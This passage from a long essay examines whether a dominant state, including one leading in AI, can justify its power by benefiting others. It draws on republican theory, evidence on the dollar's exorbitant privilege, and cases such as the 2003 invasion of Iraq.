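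The leader should also take no more than the benefit requires. Perhaps it would still find dominance worthwhile if it kept 8 of its 19 and passed on the other 11. Everyone else would then have 67, more than they would get from joint leadership. A generous hegemon could therefore be the best option for them, but one that keeps all 19 cannot defend its share by pointing to the benefits of hegemony.

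The leading state might reply that it won't provide these benefits for a smaller return. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected to a similar claim by talented people who say that high taxes would make them work less. He argued that if they could work just as hard for less, their high pay is necessary only because they choose not to, so they cannot cite that necessity to justify it. The objection is weaker against a government whose voters would refuse to fund a navy or an alliance without a large return, but even that government can say only that it is doing the best its voters will allow.

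Benefits to the world can justify a state's dominance only while they last. Suppose that after twenty years other countries can do the leader's work themselves, so that everyone else would have 58 without its dominance and still has 56 with it. The leader should then step back, but if doing so would reduce its own output from 44 to 30, it has a strong reason to stay dominant. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" is hard to reconcile with this condition, because nobody can know that a coalition's dominance will always be better than the alternatives.

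The leader can also make itself look more useful by making the alternatives worse. If it has discouraged other countries from building their own armed forces or AI companies, everyone else might have only 50 without the leader, which could then claim to be giving them 6. A fair comparison would use what they could have had if the leader had left them alone.

Someone other than the leader therefore has to judge whether it is still doing good. In the example, everyone else gains less than 2 per cent, while the leader's output rises by 76 per cent. If everyone else really ended up with 54 instead of 56, a leader that overestimated the figure by just 4 per cent would report a gain where there was a loss. It could be sincere, as Carr thought British free traders were. Goodin allows for replacing an incompetent lifeguard, but he says the decision should be made in a separate forum, not by whoever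 is on duty.

The governments that the leader claims to benefit seem the obvious judges of that claim, provided they can safely withhold approval. Their approval means little if they would suffer for withholding it, as Carney's admission about Canada suggests. In *Beyond Consent and Coercion*, Lanoszka argues that the balance of consent and coercion is a poor way to classify relations between strong and weak states.

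These conditions are strict, and probably no dominant state has met them all. Failing them does not always oblige a state to give up its power at once. A leader that takes too much could share more, and one that judges its own case could accept outside review. If the only alternative is much worse, other countries may do well to accept a leader that fails several of the conditions. But they would be accepting it as their best available option, which would not give the leader a right to the advantages it kept.

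### The kind master

Suppose the leader meets all these conditions, including outside review, and everyone else has 67. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which is unrelated to the American party, would still ask what happens if the leader changes its mind. Their central value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is liberty understood as independence from arbitrary power.

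The idea comes from Rome. In the interview *What Is Republicanism?* (Groupe d'études géopolitiques, 2024), the philosopher Philip Pettit explains that Roman republicans considered a slave unfree simply because he had a master, even one who never interfered. The slave would still have to stay in his master's favour, however much a kind master allowed him.

Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, defines one party as dominating another in a choice to the extent that it can intentionally interfere in that choice without the other's permission or control. Interference includes removing an option, penalising it, or deceiving the other party about it. Outside review protects against domination only if the reviewers can stop the leading state as well as criticise it.

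Pettit applies the same idea to states. He proposes that international law should secure "sovereign liberties", choices that every people can make without outside interference and without preventing others from doing the same. Bullying a neighbour would not be among them, so a strong state would lose no legitimate freedom if others stopped it from bullying. He judges success by whether governments can talk frankly to one another. He writes, "None must be a supplicant, none may be a master." If a foreign ministry keeps quiet about American policy to protect its access to American AI, the relationship fails this test, even if the American government has never mentioned the subject.

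States don't have feelings or lives of their own, so it is fair to ask why their freedom should matter. Pettit objects to dominating a state because of how it affects the citizens, not because he thinks dominating an organisation is bad in itself. If a people controls its government but a foreign power controls what that government can do, the people's control is worth less. When the Trump administration threatened countries that supported a plan to cut shipping emissions, it weakened the influence of those countries' voters as well as their diplomats.

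He is also wary of foreign aid from a single country. The recipients could come to depend on its goodwill, so he wants several states to provide aid together and to help the recipients' own government recover. Most plans for a benevolent leader in AI would create the same dependence, since one country or coalition would decide who received the benefits.

In *What is a Free State?* (2016), Laborde and Ronzoni extend the objection to companies and other organisations. They argue that globalisation creates unchecked power over states, and that citizens of a dominated state are themselves exposed to domination. By their reasoning, a country could escape dependence on the American government and still depend on an American company.

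Poverty and inequality link the republican objection to how gains are distributed. Lovett (2016), in *Should Republicans be Cosmopolitans?*, argues that his fellow republicans have underestimated how closely economic inequality and domination are connected. He thinks republicans should care as much about reducing poverty and inequality abroad as at home. In the invented example, the leader's output rises from less than half of everyone else's to nearly four-fifths. The leader could probably threaten or bribe the others more easily than before, even though they are slightly richer.

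Republican theorists disagree about whether an autocracy has a valid claim against being dominated. *The Domination of States* (Gädeke 2016) attributes to Pettit the view that only states that represent their people have such a claim. On that view, a democratic coalition that used AI to dominate China's government might not wrong China as a state. Gädeke replies that dominating any state also dominates its people, because it interferes with their fundamental power to decide how they are governed. She denies that a gain in individuals' freedom can make up for this. Her position gives people grounds to object to foreign powers that claim to be liberating them, but it offers little to a dissident who is in more danger from their own government.

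### Two replies to the republicans

A consequentialist, who judges arrangements by their effects on people's well-being, would treat the master's power as a risk. Suppose a generous leader would give everyone else 67 but might turn predatory and leave them with 40, while joint leadership would reliably give them 60. The others should prefer the single leader if the chance of its turning predatory is below about 26 per cent. If the leader would keep most of the gain and give them only 56, they should prefer joint leadership however trustworthy the leader is.

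This reply accounts for much of the republican objection. It can also count the harm of living cautiously, such as when a government drops a good policy for fear of offending its protector. Republicans would say it still misses something, because the slave of a reliably kind master has a complaint even if the risk of mistreatment is tiny. That seems right about slavery but is less convincing about states, because a government may reasonably accept some dependence to keep its citizens alive.

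Republicans who want as little domination as possible also have to count the domination that a hegemon prevents. Kuwait depended heavily on the United States after its liberation in 1991, but Iraq had occupied it for the seven months before that. A small country beside an aggressive neighbour may only be able to choose which state dominates it. Republicans can answer that a group of states could have protected Kuwait, as Pettit would prefer, but in 1990 no group could have done so without American forces.

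Defenders of a dominant state can also reply that some dominance is unavoidable. Countries differ so much in size and wealth that no treaty will make Luxembourg as powerful as the United States, and Pettit himself assumes that the world will remain divided into separate states. But how far powerful states have to answer to weaker ones can vary.

Lanoszka distinguishes two kinds of relationship between a leading state and its followers. In the first, the leader can impose its will whenever it likes and followers cannot leave peacefully. In the second, followers give the leader something like a power of attorney. The Cold War provides examples of both, although the United States and the Soviet Union were each far stronger than their allies. In 1966 France withdrew from NATO's integrated military command and told American troops to leave, and they did. When Hungary announced in 1956 that it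 was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union had already begun sending in more troops, and it crushed the new government within days.

Even so, France had its own nuclear weapons and stayed in the alliance. A peaceful exit is worth less to a country with no alternative, and most countries could be in that position if one state led decisively in AI. Whether a leading state could limit itself by treaty, shared control or technical means is a separate question.

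The point about unavoidable dominance may excuse a country for being large, rich or first with an invention, as long as others can hold it to account. Its supporters tend to overlook that it doesn't excuse a policy of primacy. A government that wants a 24-month lead in AI instead of an eight-month one is choosing to have more power over other countries, so it needs to show that they would benefit from the extra 16 months.

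## Who gains from the public goods a dominant state supplies: the case of the dollar

The dollar is one of the easier cases for checking whether a dominant state benefits others. This is usually hard to check, because nobody can count the wars the state prevented. But statisticians have recorded for decades what Americans own abroad and what foreigners own in the United States, so economists can estimate who gains from the dollar's special position, and by how much.

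### What the world gets from the dollar

A reserve currency is one that governments hold in large amounts as savings for emergencies. More than half of the world's reserves are in dollars, held mostly as US government bonds. These bonds give savers everywhere a safe asset, which they expect they can sell quickly at a predictable price even in a panic.

Dollars are also a common means of payment. A Chinese importer may have no Brazilian reais and a Brazilian farmer may not want yuan, but both can use dollars. The dollar was on one side of 89 per cent of currency trades in 2025, compared with 29 per cent for the euro, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *The U.S. Dollar’s Role as a Reserve Currency* (2026). When foreign banks run short of the dollars they owe, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, can create more and lend them.

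These services come close to being public goods. One country's use of dollars does not stop others from using them, and the currency becomes more useful as more people accept it. But the American government can bar a bank or a whole country from dollar payments, so everyone benefits only while it keeps access open.

### The French complaint

Under the Bretton Woods system, the United States could pay its foreign bills in its own currency, while other countries had to export or borrow to get dollars. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, then France's finance minister, coined the phrase "exorbitant privilege" for this advantage in 1965.

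Gourinchas and Rey (2022), in *Exorbitant Privilege and Exorbitant Duty*, recount how the French economist Jacques Rueff explained the problem with the dollar system. When Americans bought more from France than they sold there, they paid in dollars. French exporters exchanged the dollars for francs at the Banque de France, which then invested them in the United States. Rueff called the dollar a boomerang and compared the system to a game of marbles in which the winners give their marbles back after every round.

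France earned interest on its dollars, so it was not giving its goods away. But the interest was low, and American companies were meanwhile buying French businesses that could earn much more.

### How the gains arise

The United States earns seigniorage, the profit from issuing money, when foreigners hold its banknotes. A foreigner must give up $100 worth of goods or services for a $100 note, which costs a few cents to print and pays no interest. If foreigners held $1 trillion in notes and the government would otherwise have borrowed that sum at 4 per cent, it would save $40 billion a year, only a little over 0.1 per cent of American GDP.

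Foreign demand for safe dollars also lets the US government borrow more cheaply. And the country as a whole can earn a higher return on what it owns abroad than it pays on what it owes. The invented figures below show how, assuming shares return 8 per cent in a normal year and bonds return 2 per cent.

| | Shares | Bonds | Total | Income in a normal year | Value if shares fall 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
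| **Americans own abroad** | 70 | 30 | 100 | 6.2 | 72 |
| **Foreigners own in the US** | 40 | 80 | 120 | 4.8 | 104 |
| **Difference** | 30 | −50 | −20 | 1.4 | −32 |

The United States owes 20 more than it owns in this example, yet it receives 1.4 more than it pays, because it owns mostly shares and owes mostly bonds. It could import 1.4 more than it exports every year without going further into debt. If its assets and liabilities both returned 5 per cent, it would pay foreigners a net 1 a year.

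Much of this advantage is a reward for taking risks, which any willing investor could earn. Suppose an equally safe borrower whose currency nobody needed would have to pay 2.5 per cent on its bonds. The United States then saves half a percentage point on the 80 it owes in bonds, and only this saving of 0.4 a year is a hegemonic rent. The other 1.0 is compensation for risk, since a 40 per cent fall in share prices would raise the country's net debt from 20 to 32.

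### How large the return gap is

Gourinchas and Rey estimate that between 1952 and 2015 the United States earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more on its foreign assets than it paid on its foreign liabilities. They started from Treasury surveys of 1941 and 1943, then tracked purchases, sales and price changes.

The official figures are not fully consistent. Suppose foreigners hold 100 in American bonds in January, buy 10 more during the year, and hold only 105 in December, though prices do not seem to have changed. The bonds may have lost 5 in value without this being recorded, in which case foreigners earned less than it seemed. Or the recorded returns could be right and statisticians overstated the purchases. The gap in returns is 3.1 points if Gourinchas and Rey treat all such discrepancies as changes in value, and 1.9 if they treat them all as errors in purchases and sales.

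They also calculated the gap assuming that the United States has no advantage in direct investment, which means owning whole companies or large stakes in them, and found a gap of about 1 point. The direct investment data are suspect because companies can overstate their foreign profits for tax reasons.

Curcuru, Dvorak and Warnock (2008), in *Cross-Border Returns Differentials*, argued that earlier estimates were too high because they relied on revised figures that were inconsistent with one another. Using monthly data on shares and bonds, they found a gap close to zero between what the United States earned and what it paid, and concluded that it could not count on earning substantially more. Curcuru, Thomas and Warnock, in *On Returns Differentials*, trace most of the remaining gap to direct investment. If they are right, the gain goes mainly to American multinationals, and it may come as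 much from their management and accounting as from the dollar.

More recent evidence also points to a small gap. *Exorbitant Changes in Three Parts* (Tabova and Warnock, 2025) uses detailed records of foreigners' holdings of American shares and bonds, and Americans' holdings of foreign ones, from 2003 to 2022. A simple average of yearly returns from aggregate data gives a gap of 1.9 points for those years, but it doesn't account for how much money investors had at stake each year. Someone who invests 100, gains 10 per cent, adds 50 and then loses 10 per cent has an average return of zero but has lost money at a rate of 2.4 per cent a year. Using the detailed records and allowing for when money was invested, Tabova and Warnock found that Americans earned 5.02 per cent a year and foreigners earned 5.03.

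The study leaves out direct investment, so it does not show that the whole gap was zero. American shares also did unusually well in those years, which raised foreigners' returns and may not happen again.

Much of the advantage may come from being rich rather than from being dominant. Nievas and Sodano (2024), in *Has the US exorbitant privilege become a rich world privilege*, compared 216 economies and found that the gap between what countries earn on foreign assets and what they pay on liabilities has grown since 2000 for the richest fifth.

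### What the United States loses in a crisis

Gourinchas, Rey and Govillot (2012), in *Exorbitant Privilege and Exorbitant Duty*, argued that the United States has an "exorbitant duty" in crises to match its privilege in normal times. Between late 2007 and early 2009, its net foreign assets fell by about 20 per cent of GDP, with some 14 points of this due to changes in value. Americans lost money on their many foreign shares as prices fell around the world, while the American government bonds that foreigners held kept their value. The dollar also rose by about 8 per cent. Britain, Russia, Brazil and the emerging economies of Asia gained most. The United States lost another 16 per cent of GDP in this way during the euro crisis of 2010–12.

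Gourinchas and Rey see the return gap as an insurance premium that the rest of the world pays in normal years. In a simple version of their model, two countries of equal size differ only in their risk aversion, which is 2 in the bolder country and 5 in the more cautious one. The bolder country borrows from the other and holds 5/(2 + 5), or about 71 per cent, of the world's shares. If world output falls by 10 per cent, consumption falls by about 14 per cent in the bolder country and 6 per cent in the cautious one. In return, the bolder country consumes more than it produces on average, and both countries prefer this arrangement to bearing their own risks.

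"Duty" is a generous word for these losses, since the US government never promised to bear them and American investors lost money because they had bought risky assets. The 2008 crisis also began in the American mortgage market, so some of the transfer made up for damage that American lenders helped cause. The model treats a global shock the same way wherever it starts, which is reasonable for explaining payments but less so for deciding who deserves credit.

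Other economists interpret the return gap as a monopoly rent rather than a premium foreigners pay for insurance. If they are right, a second supplier of safe assets could give foreigners the same protection for less. The losses of 2008 show that the United States provides some insurance, but not that it charges a fair price.

The model also predicts trouble if the American economy keeps shrinking relative to the world's. Other countries would want more insurance from the United States even as its share of the world economy fell, so its losses in a crisis would grow. Investors might then doubt that it could bear those losses and rush to sell dollars, as governments once rushed to exchange dollars for gold.

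### Emergency dollars

The Federal Reserve provides a more deliberate kind of help through swap lines. It sends dollars to a foreign central bank in exchange for that bank's currency, and the two agree to reverse the swap later. The foreign central bank can then lend the dollars to banks in its country, at its own risk (Council on Foreign Relations, *Central Bank Currency Swaps Tracker*). Swap lines supplied more than half a trillion dollars during the 2008 crisis and the pandemic, and five are now permanent, according to *The Federal Reserve as the World's Unofficial Central Bank* (Wang 2026).

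Making these loans was close to the job that Kindleberger thought nobody had done in 1931. It cost the United States very little, since the borrowers repaid them with interest. Without the loans, foreign banks might have had to sell their American assets in a hurry, which would have made the crisis in the United States worse.

The Fed chooses which central banks to help. During the 2008 crisis it opened swap lines to fourteen of them, but not to China's or India's. Bove (2026), in *Dollar swaps were once emergency lifelines for foreign powers*, describes a fear that Trump will use swap lines to win political favours.

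A dispute over a different lending programme shows how politics can affect dollar lending. In August 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the Fed should raise its $60 billion limit on how much any one foreign authority can borrow in dollars against American bonds. Japan planned to borrow this way to support the yen. *The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (Money, Banking and Financial Markets, 2026) objected that a higher limit would give a foreign government short-term control over the size of the Fed's balance sheet. Japan is a close ally and might well deserve help, but dollar loans are less dependable insurance for a country that needs an administration's support to get them.

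### Whether the privilege has ended

Foreigners have also gained from the American stock market's long boom. Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2025) report in *The End of Privilege* that by late 2023 America's liabilities to the rest of the world exceeded its foreign assets by 60 per cent of its GDP. They attribute this mainly to the rising value of American companies. In a 2021 presentation, Atkeson and colleagues used round numbers to show that foreigners had gained the equivalent of about 45 per cent of American GDP, because they owned about 30 per cent of the shares in companies whose value had risen by 150 per cent of GDP.

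They judge the effect of rising share prices on a representative American household to have been "quite negative". If companies become more valuable because more of their revenue goes to profits and less to wages, American workers lose income and some of it goes to shareholders abroad.

Atkeson and colleagues use "privilege" to mean the United States' ability to spend more than it earns without building up much foreign debt, as the American Economic Association's *Understanding the US net foreign asset position* (2025) explains. That ability seems to have disappeared for now, though a fall in American share prices would reduce the debt again. The US government could still be borrowing more cheaply because of the dollar's position.

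### How payment systems became a weapon

Estimates of returns leave out the political power that the United States gets from its position in world finance. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how networks that companies built for efficiency came to give a few states this power.

One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system developed by a single New York bank. Each new member made it more useful to the others. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank could hardly do international business without it.

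A state with authority over such a hub can demand its data, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", or cut others off from it, which they call the "chokepoint effect". SWIFT refused to share its records with an international anti-money-laundering body in 1992, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the US Treasury obtained them by subpoena. SWIFT found the subpoenas especially hard to resist because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia.

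In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure and worried about Iran's nuclear programme, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. Getting them reconnected became one of Iran's main aims in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement. In 2018, after Trump abandoned the agreement, SWIFT disconnected important Iranian institutions again under threat of American sanctions, although the EU objected.

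A defender of American leadership could call the 2012 sanctions a public good, since many countries wanted to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The second round is harder to defend this way because the United States used its financial power to override the policy of its allies, whose banks and companies could not risk losing access to American finance.

Control of a hub does not always lead to coercion. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States dominated the internet at least as much as it dominated finance, but largely avoided cutting countries off. American law gave the government few tools for ordering technology companies to do so, and the government thought an open internet served its interests. It did use the internet for surveillance.

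### Miran's bill

Stephen Miran thinks the United States gets too little in return for supplying the dollar. He first made the argument in a November 2024 paper for the investment firm Hudson Bay Capital. Miran (2025), by then chairman of Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, called American military protection and the dollar "global public goods" and said other countries should help pay for them, in *CEA Chairman Steve Miran Hudson Institute Event Remarks*.

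He argues that foreigners who buy dollars as savings push up the currency's price. American goods then cost more abroad, imports become cheaper, and factories close. He blames this for the loss of more than a third of American manufacturing jobs since their peak, and for a 40 per cent drop in the country's share of world manufacturing.

He suggests that other countries could pay by accepting American tariffs without retaliating, opening their markets, buying more American weapons, building factories in the United States, or sending the Treasury money. He expects countries with large trade surpluses to bear most of the cost of tariffs because they cannot easily sell their goods elsewhere.

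Miran is right that some Americans gain and others lose. A strong dollar helps people who buy imports and hurts workers who make goods for export. But he probably blames the dollar for too much, since manufacturing has also employed a shrinking share of workers in Germany and Japan, which have had large trade surpluses. He admits that demand for dollars has kept American borrowing costs low, but in the speech he does not estimate how much this is worth or subtract it from the costs he describes.

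If Gourinchas and Rey are right about the return gap, foreigners have already been paying in most years by accepting low returns. If Tabova and Warnock are right, foreigners have paid little or nothing through their shares and bonds since 2003, and Miran's complaint is stronger.

The administration also wants to keep the reserve-currency role that Miran describes as a burden. Conversable Economist's *Does the US Benefit When the US Dollar Is the Global Reserve* (2025) contrasts his argument with a threat to put 100 per cent tariffs on countries that leave the dollar. Phenomenal World (2025) points to the same tension. Miran could reply that the role is worth keeping on better terms. But his argument about tariffs belongs to the coercive strand of hegemonic stability theory, because it shows only that the United States has the market power to make other countries pay, not that they owe it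 anything.

### The dollar's standing in 2025 and 2026

The dollar fell by more than 10 per cent against other major currencies in the first half of 2025, its largest such fall since 1973. Its share of reserves also fell, but Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz (2025), in *Dollar’s Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter*, found almost no change after adjusting for exchange rates. When the dollar weakens, the euros a central bank already holds are worth more dollars, so the dollar's share of its reserves falls even if the bank sells no dollars.

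A year later the dollar's share was 56.7 per cent, slightly lower than in the previous quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026). Reserve managers seem to want fewer dollars in future. La Tribune's *Les banques centrales accélèrent leur diversification du dollar vers l’or et l’euro* (2026) reports a survey in which only 5 per cent planned to add dollars, compared with 16 per cent for euros and 32 per cent for gold. Gold pays no interest, but foreign governments cannot freeze it if its owner keeps it at home.

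Official reserves are also a less complete measure of the dollar's role than they used to be. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026), Brad Setser and Alex Etra show that Asian governments now hold much of their foreign wealth through state banks and pension funds. About 70 per cent of the foreign-currency assets that Chinese state banks hold abroad are in dollars, compared with 55 per cent of China's official reserves in 2019, the last year for which China published a figure. Prasad (2026) finds that the dollar's share of international payments has risen in the last couple of years, while the Chinese currency's share has fallen from a peak of 4 per cent in 2023 to 3 per cent.

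### Rent and mutual gain

The dollar is good evidence that a self-interested state can supply something that benefits others. Foreigners buy American bonds by choice, and in 2008 only the Federal Reserve could create the dollars that foreign banks needed. The financial rent that the United States receives in exchange is probably modest. If most of the gap between what it earns on foreign assets and what it pays foreign investors is a reward for risk, the rent is much smaller than that gap.

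Still, people's continued use of the dollar does not show that its terms are fair, because each user stays partly because others do. Suppose every country would gain 5 a year if they all moved to a currency that no government could use for sanctions, but a country that moved alone would lose 20 a year. Unless they could coordinate, they would all stay. The United States could make its terms almost 20 a year worse for each country before any of them had reason to leave alone.

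Much of the rent may therefore be political influence, which does not appear in financial accounts. This influence also harms some people more than others. Five foreign central banks have a permanent right to swap their currencies for dollars, while ordinary Iranians lost much of their access to foreign banking over decisions they did not make. Most other countries have probably benefited financially, but how they fare politically depends on whether they agree with Washington about whom to punish.

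## What unchecked power does to good intentions

A state with the power to decide whom to punish may choose the wrong target. Supporters of a benevolent hegemon expect a decent government to make fewer such mistakes than a brutal one. Critics reply that unchecked power makes even decent governments worse at judging their own actions.

### Unbalanced power, whoever holds it

In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz wrote that "unbalanced power, whoever wields it, is a potential danger to others." He accepted that the United States meant well, but argued that a dominant state defines peace and justice to its own liking, and other states may want something else. America's founders had warned against unchecked power at home, and Waltz asked whether it was any less dangerous among nations.

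He also thought a serious rival makes a state's policy steadier. During the Cold War, allies could rely on American protection because protecting them seemed to serve American security. Without a threat, he argued, policy becomes "sporadic and self-willed". An unchecked state may therefore neglect people as well as attack them. In Bosnia, for example, the United States failed to respond to a genocidal war until Senator Bob Dole moved to make it an issue in the coming presidential election.

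The Cold War also shows a weakness in this argument. Waltz himself cites the American campaign to undermine Salvador Allende, Chile's elected president, in the early 1970s. The Soviet Union did not protect Allende, and fear of Soviet influence was one of Washington's reasons for interfering. A distant rival often cannot stop a strong state from interfering in a small country.

### Niebuhr and Fulbright on national virtue

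The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought the danger lay in a nation's opinion of itself. In *The Irony of American History* (1952), he called a situation ironic if a virtue or strength turned into a fault because of an unnoticed vanity. He contrasted this with tragedy, in which someone knowingly does wrong for a greater good, as he thought the United States did when it threatened to use atomic bombs to keep the peace. Understanding a tragic choice does not make it easier, but an ironic situation has to change once people understand it, because they either become humbler or insist on their virtue more desperately.

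Niebuhr wanted the United States to use its power against communism, but he rejected the belief that any nation could do so with "perfect disinterestedness". If one side won a nuclear war, he expected it to be so powerful that its rule would almost certainly be unjust.

J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, made a similar criticism of the Vietnam War. In *The Arrogance of Power* (1966), excerpted by Foreign Policy In Focus, he wrote that "power tends to confuse itself with virtue". He argued that a strong nation takes its strength as proof that it has better people and institutions, and concludes that it should remake others in its image. He thought a powerful nation was most dangerous when it lacked self-confidence, because it "can admit of no error". Fulbright had himself made the mistake of steering through the Senate the 1964 resolution that President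 Johnson used to expand the war. Only two senators voted against it.

Niebuhr and Fulbright can explain Vietnam better than Waltz can, because their arguments still apply when the United States has a rival, as it did then. But weak governments also believe in their own virtue, so showing that power is to blame requires explaining how it makes self-deception worse.

### How power can spoil judgement

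A strong state loses less when it makes a mistake. Suppose a government is deciding whether to start a war and ignores the harm to people in the other country. It expects to gain 50 if the war goes well. If it would lose 100 in a failed war, because a rival would exploit the defeat, the war is worth starting only if the chance of success is above 67 per cent. If it would lose only 20, a 29 per cent chance is enough.

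A strong state's leaders may also hear less of the truth, because their officials want promotion and their allies want protection. Fulbright noticed that countries that depended on the United States for defence, aid or export markets mostly kept quiet about Vietnam. Carney admitted much the same about Canada sixty years later.

A country's goals can also grow with its power. A country that cannot overthrow a distant dictator does not need to decide whether it should. In a 1967 speech that McGraw Hill reprints, Fulbright said that American power was becoming an end in itself as it grew. Kristol and Kagan also accepted that goals grow with power, but they welcomed this. They thought the United States should go abroad to destroy monsters because it now could.

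These problems need different remedies. Independent advisers can correct bad information, but they do little to restrain a leader who has nothing to lose or wants too much.

### Iraq, 2003

President George W. Bush said that he was invading Iraq to disarm it, end Saddam Hussein's support for terrorism and free the Iraqi people. Many of his officials had wanted to overthrow Saddam for years. *Benevolent Global Hegemony*, an article in Logos, notes that 11 of the 18 signatories of a 1998 letter calling for regime change in Iraq took posts in his administration. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wanted to attack Iraq immediately, partly because it looked easy. He thought its brittle dictatorship might break in a few weeks. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, replied that attacking without evidence of Iraqi involvement would alienate allies.

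In October 2002 American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. Much of the case on biological weapons came from one defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made up his story.

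The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, but said the analysts had worked in an environment that did not encourage scepticism. Officials treated unwelcome forecasts about the occupation more harshly. When General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told the Senate that the occupation would take several hundred thousand soldiers, Wolfowitz publicly called such estimates "wildly off the mark".

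French and German agencies also suspected that Iraq had kept some weapons, so American power does not fully explain the intelligence failure. But their governments wanted to let United Nations inspectors, who had found no stockpiles in several months of work, continue. More inspections would probably have corrected the mistaken beliefs these governments partly shared with the United States, which was powerful enough to invade without waiting for the results.

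Allied opposition did not stop the war. France and Germany objected, as did Russia, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from its territory. The United States and Britain gave up seeking a second Security Council resolution and invaded anyway. Tony Blair had the "voice opportunities" Ikenberry describes, but he had already promised his support in a July 2002 note to Bush that began, "I will be with you, whatever." Britain's official inquiry, under John Chilcot, published the note and concluded in 2016 that Blair had overestimated his influence over American decisions.

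Estimates of the deaths in Iraq vary widely. Iraq Body Count, which relies mainly on press reports and official records, has documented about 187,000 to 211,000 civilian deaths from violence since 2003. Amy Hagopian and colleagues surveyed Iraqi households and estimated in PLOS Medicine (2013) that there had been 405,000 excess deaths from all causes by 2011, with a range of 48,000 to 751,000. About 4,500 American soldiers died. In 2023 Neta Crawford, of Brown University's Costs of War project, put the American cost of the wars in Iraq and Syria at $1.79 trillion, or $2.89 trillion including veterans' care until 2050.

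Even on Iraq Body Count's lower figure, more than 40 Iraqi civilians died for every American soldier. American voters re-elected Bush in 2004. Iraqis gained contested elections and escaped a government that had killed tens of thousands of Kurds in 1988 alone, but they had no say in whether these gains were worth the war.

### Whether the idea or the execution failed

Defenders of the invasion often blame the occupation. In May 2003 the American administrator, Paul Bremer, dissolved the Iraqi army and barred senior members of Saddam's party from public jobs, which left many armed men without work. Violence fell sharply after Bush sent more troops in 2007, although Sunni tribes had also begun to turn against al-Qaeda. Other defenders blame the intelligence and say the policy would have been right if the weapons had existed.

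Planners made the occupation of Iraq worse than it had to be by sending too few troops, partly because they expected a quick and welcome victory. The same confidence had led to the war. The insurgency would have happened even if Iraq had possessed chemical weapons, as the intelligence claimed, because American soldiers would still have had to govern a divided country whose army the United States had disbanded.

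The stronger reply is that other interventions succeeded. The American-led coalition freed Kuwait in 1991. NATO's bombing helped end the war in Bosnia in 1995. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days, and hundreds of thousands of Kosovo Albanians then returned home. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilians killed by the bombing, while NATO lost nobody in combat. The Security Council had not authorised that war, and Russia would have vetoed it. A check that could have stopped the invasion of Iraq would have stopped the intervention in Kosovo too.

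Nobody with enough power intervened in Rwanda in 1994, when a genocide killed at least half a million people. Anyone who wants to limit dominant states has to consider the risk that those limits could lead to more such cases.

The successful wars had narrower aims than the invasion of Iraq. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush ended the Gulf War once Kuwait was free, partly because his coalition had not agreed to anything more. But allies do not always keep aims narrow. In 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect Libyan civilians, and NATO went on bombing until rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, after which civil war followed. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the intervention had drifted from protecting civilians into regime change.

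### Monteiro's count of wars

Individual cases cannot show whether dominant states fight more often. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Nuno Monteiro compared wars between states in three periods. He measured each period in great-power years, so a year with five great powers counts as five.

| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–89 | One, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Great-power years** | 791 | 88 | 22 |
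| **Years at war** | 143 | 14 | 13 |
| **Share of years at war** | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| **Wars involving a great power** | 33 | 3 | 4 |

Monteiro argued that unipolarity itself creates incentives for such wars. In the Cold War, a small state threatened by one superpower could turn to the other for help, and a local dispute then became a confrontation between the two. Under unipolarity, a small state has no such sponsor. Because it is unsure of the dominant state's intentions, it may build up its weapons, and the dominant state may attack to prevent this. Such wars can happen even if the dominant state only wants to preserve the existing order, and it will have more reasons to fight if it wants to remake that order.

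Wohlforth (2012), whose earlier work Monteiro was criticising, praised Monteiro's theory but rejected his count. He pointed out that by most measures, including an individual's chance of dying in organised violence, the period after 1990 was the most peaceful on record. He called Monteiro's measure a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". He also doubted that the theory explained the long fights against insurgents that made those two wars so costly.

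Eleven of the 13 years at war did come after the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001. The comparison with earlier periods also exaggerates the change, because the earlier figures are averages that include great powers that were not fighting. The United States fought in Korea during four calendar years and in Vietnam during nine, about 30 per cent of the years from 1946 to 1989. Its share of years at war then doubled, rather than nearly quadrupling as in the table. That is still a large increase, but 22 years and four wars are too few to establish a general rule.

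Monteiro and Wohlforth also measured different things. A dominant state could fight more often while the world became safer, if its power prevented larger wars between others. But Wohlforth would have to show that American power caused the peace. He wrote before the worst years of the wars in Syria, Ethiopia and Ukraine, and the United States was still far stronger than any other country when the Syrian war began.

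Wohlforth hoped that an "Iraq syndrome" would restrain the United States, as the Vietnam War once had, but Monteiro expected the wars to continue as long as American dominance lasted.

### Kennedy's overstretch

A dominant state might eventually exhaust itself. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy argued that great powers decline when their military commitments outgrow the economies that pay for them. He called this "imperial overstretch" and thought the United States was at risk. Waltz likewise expected dominant powers to weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad.

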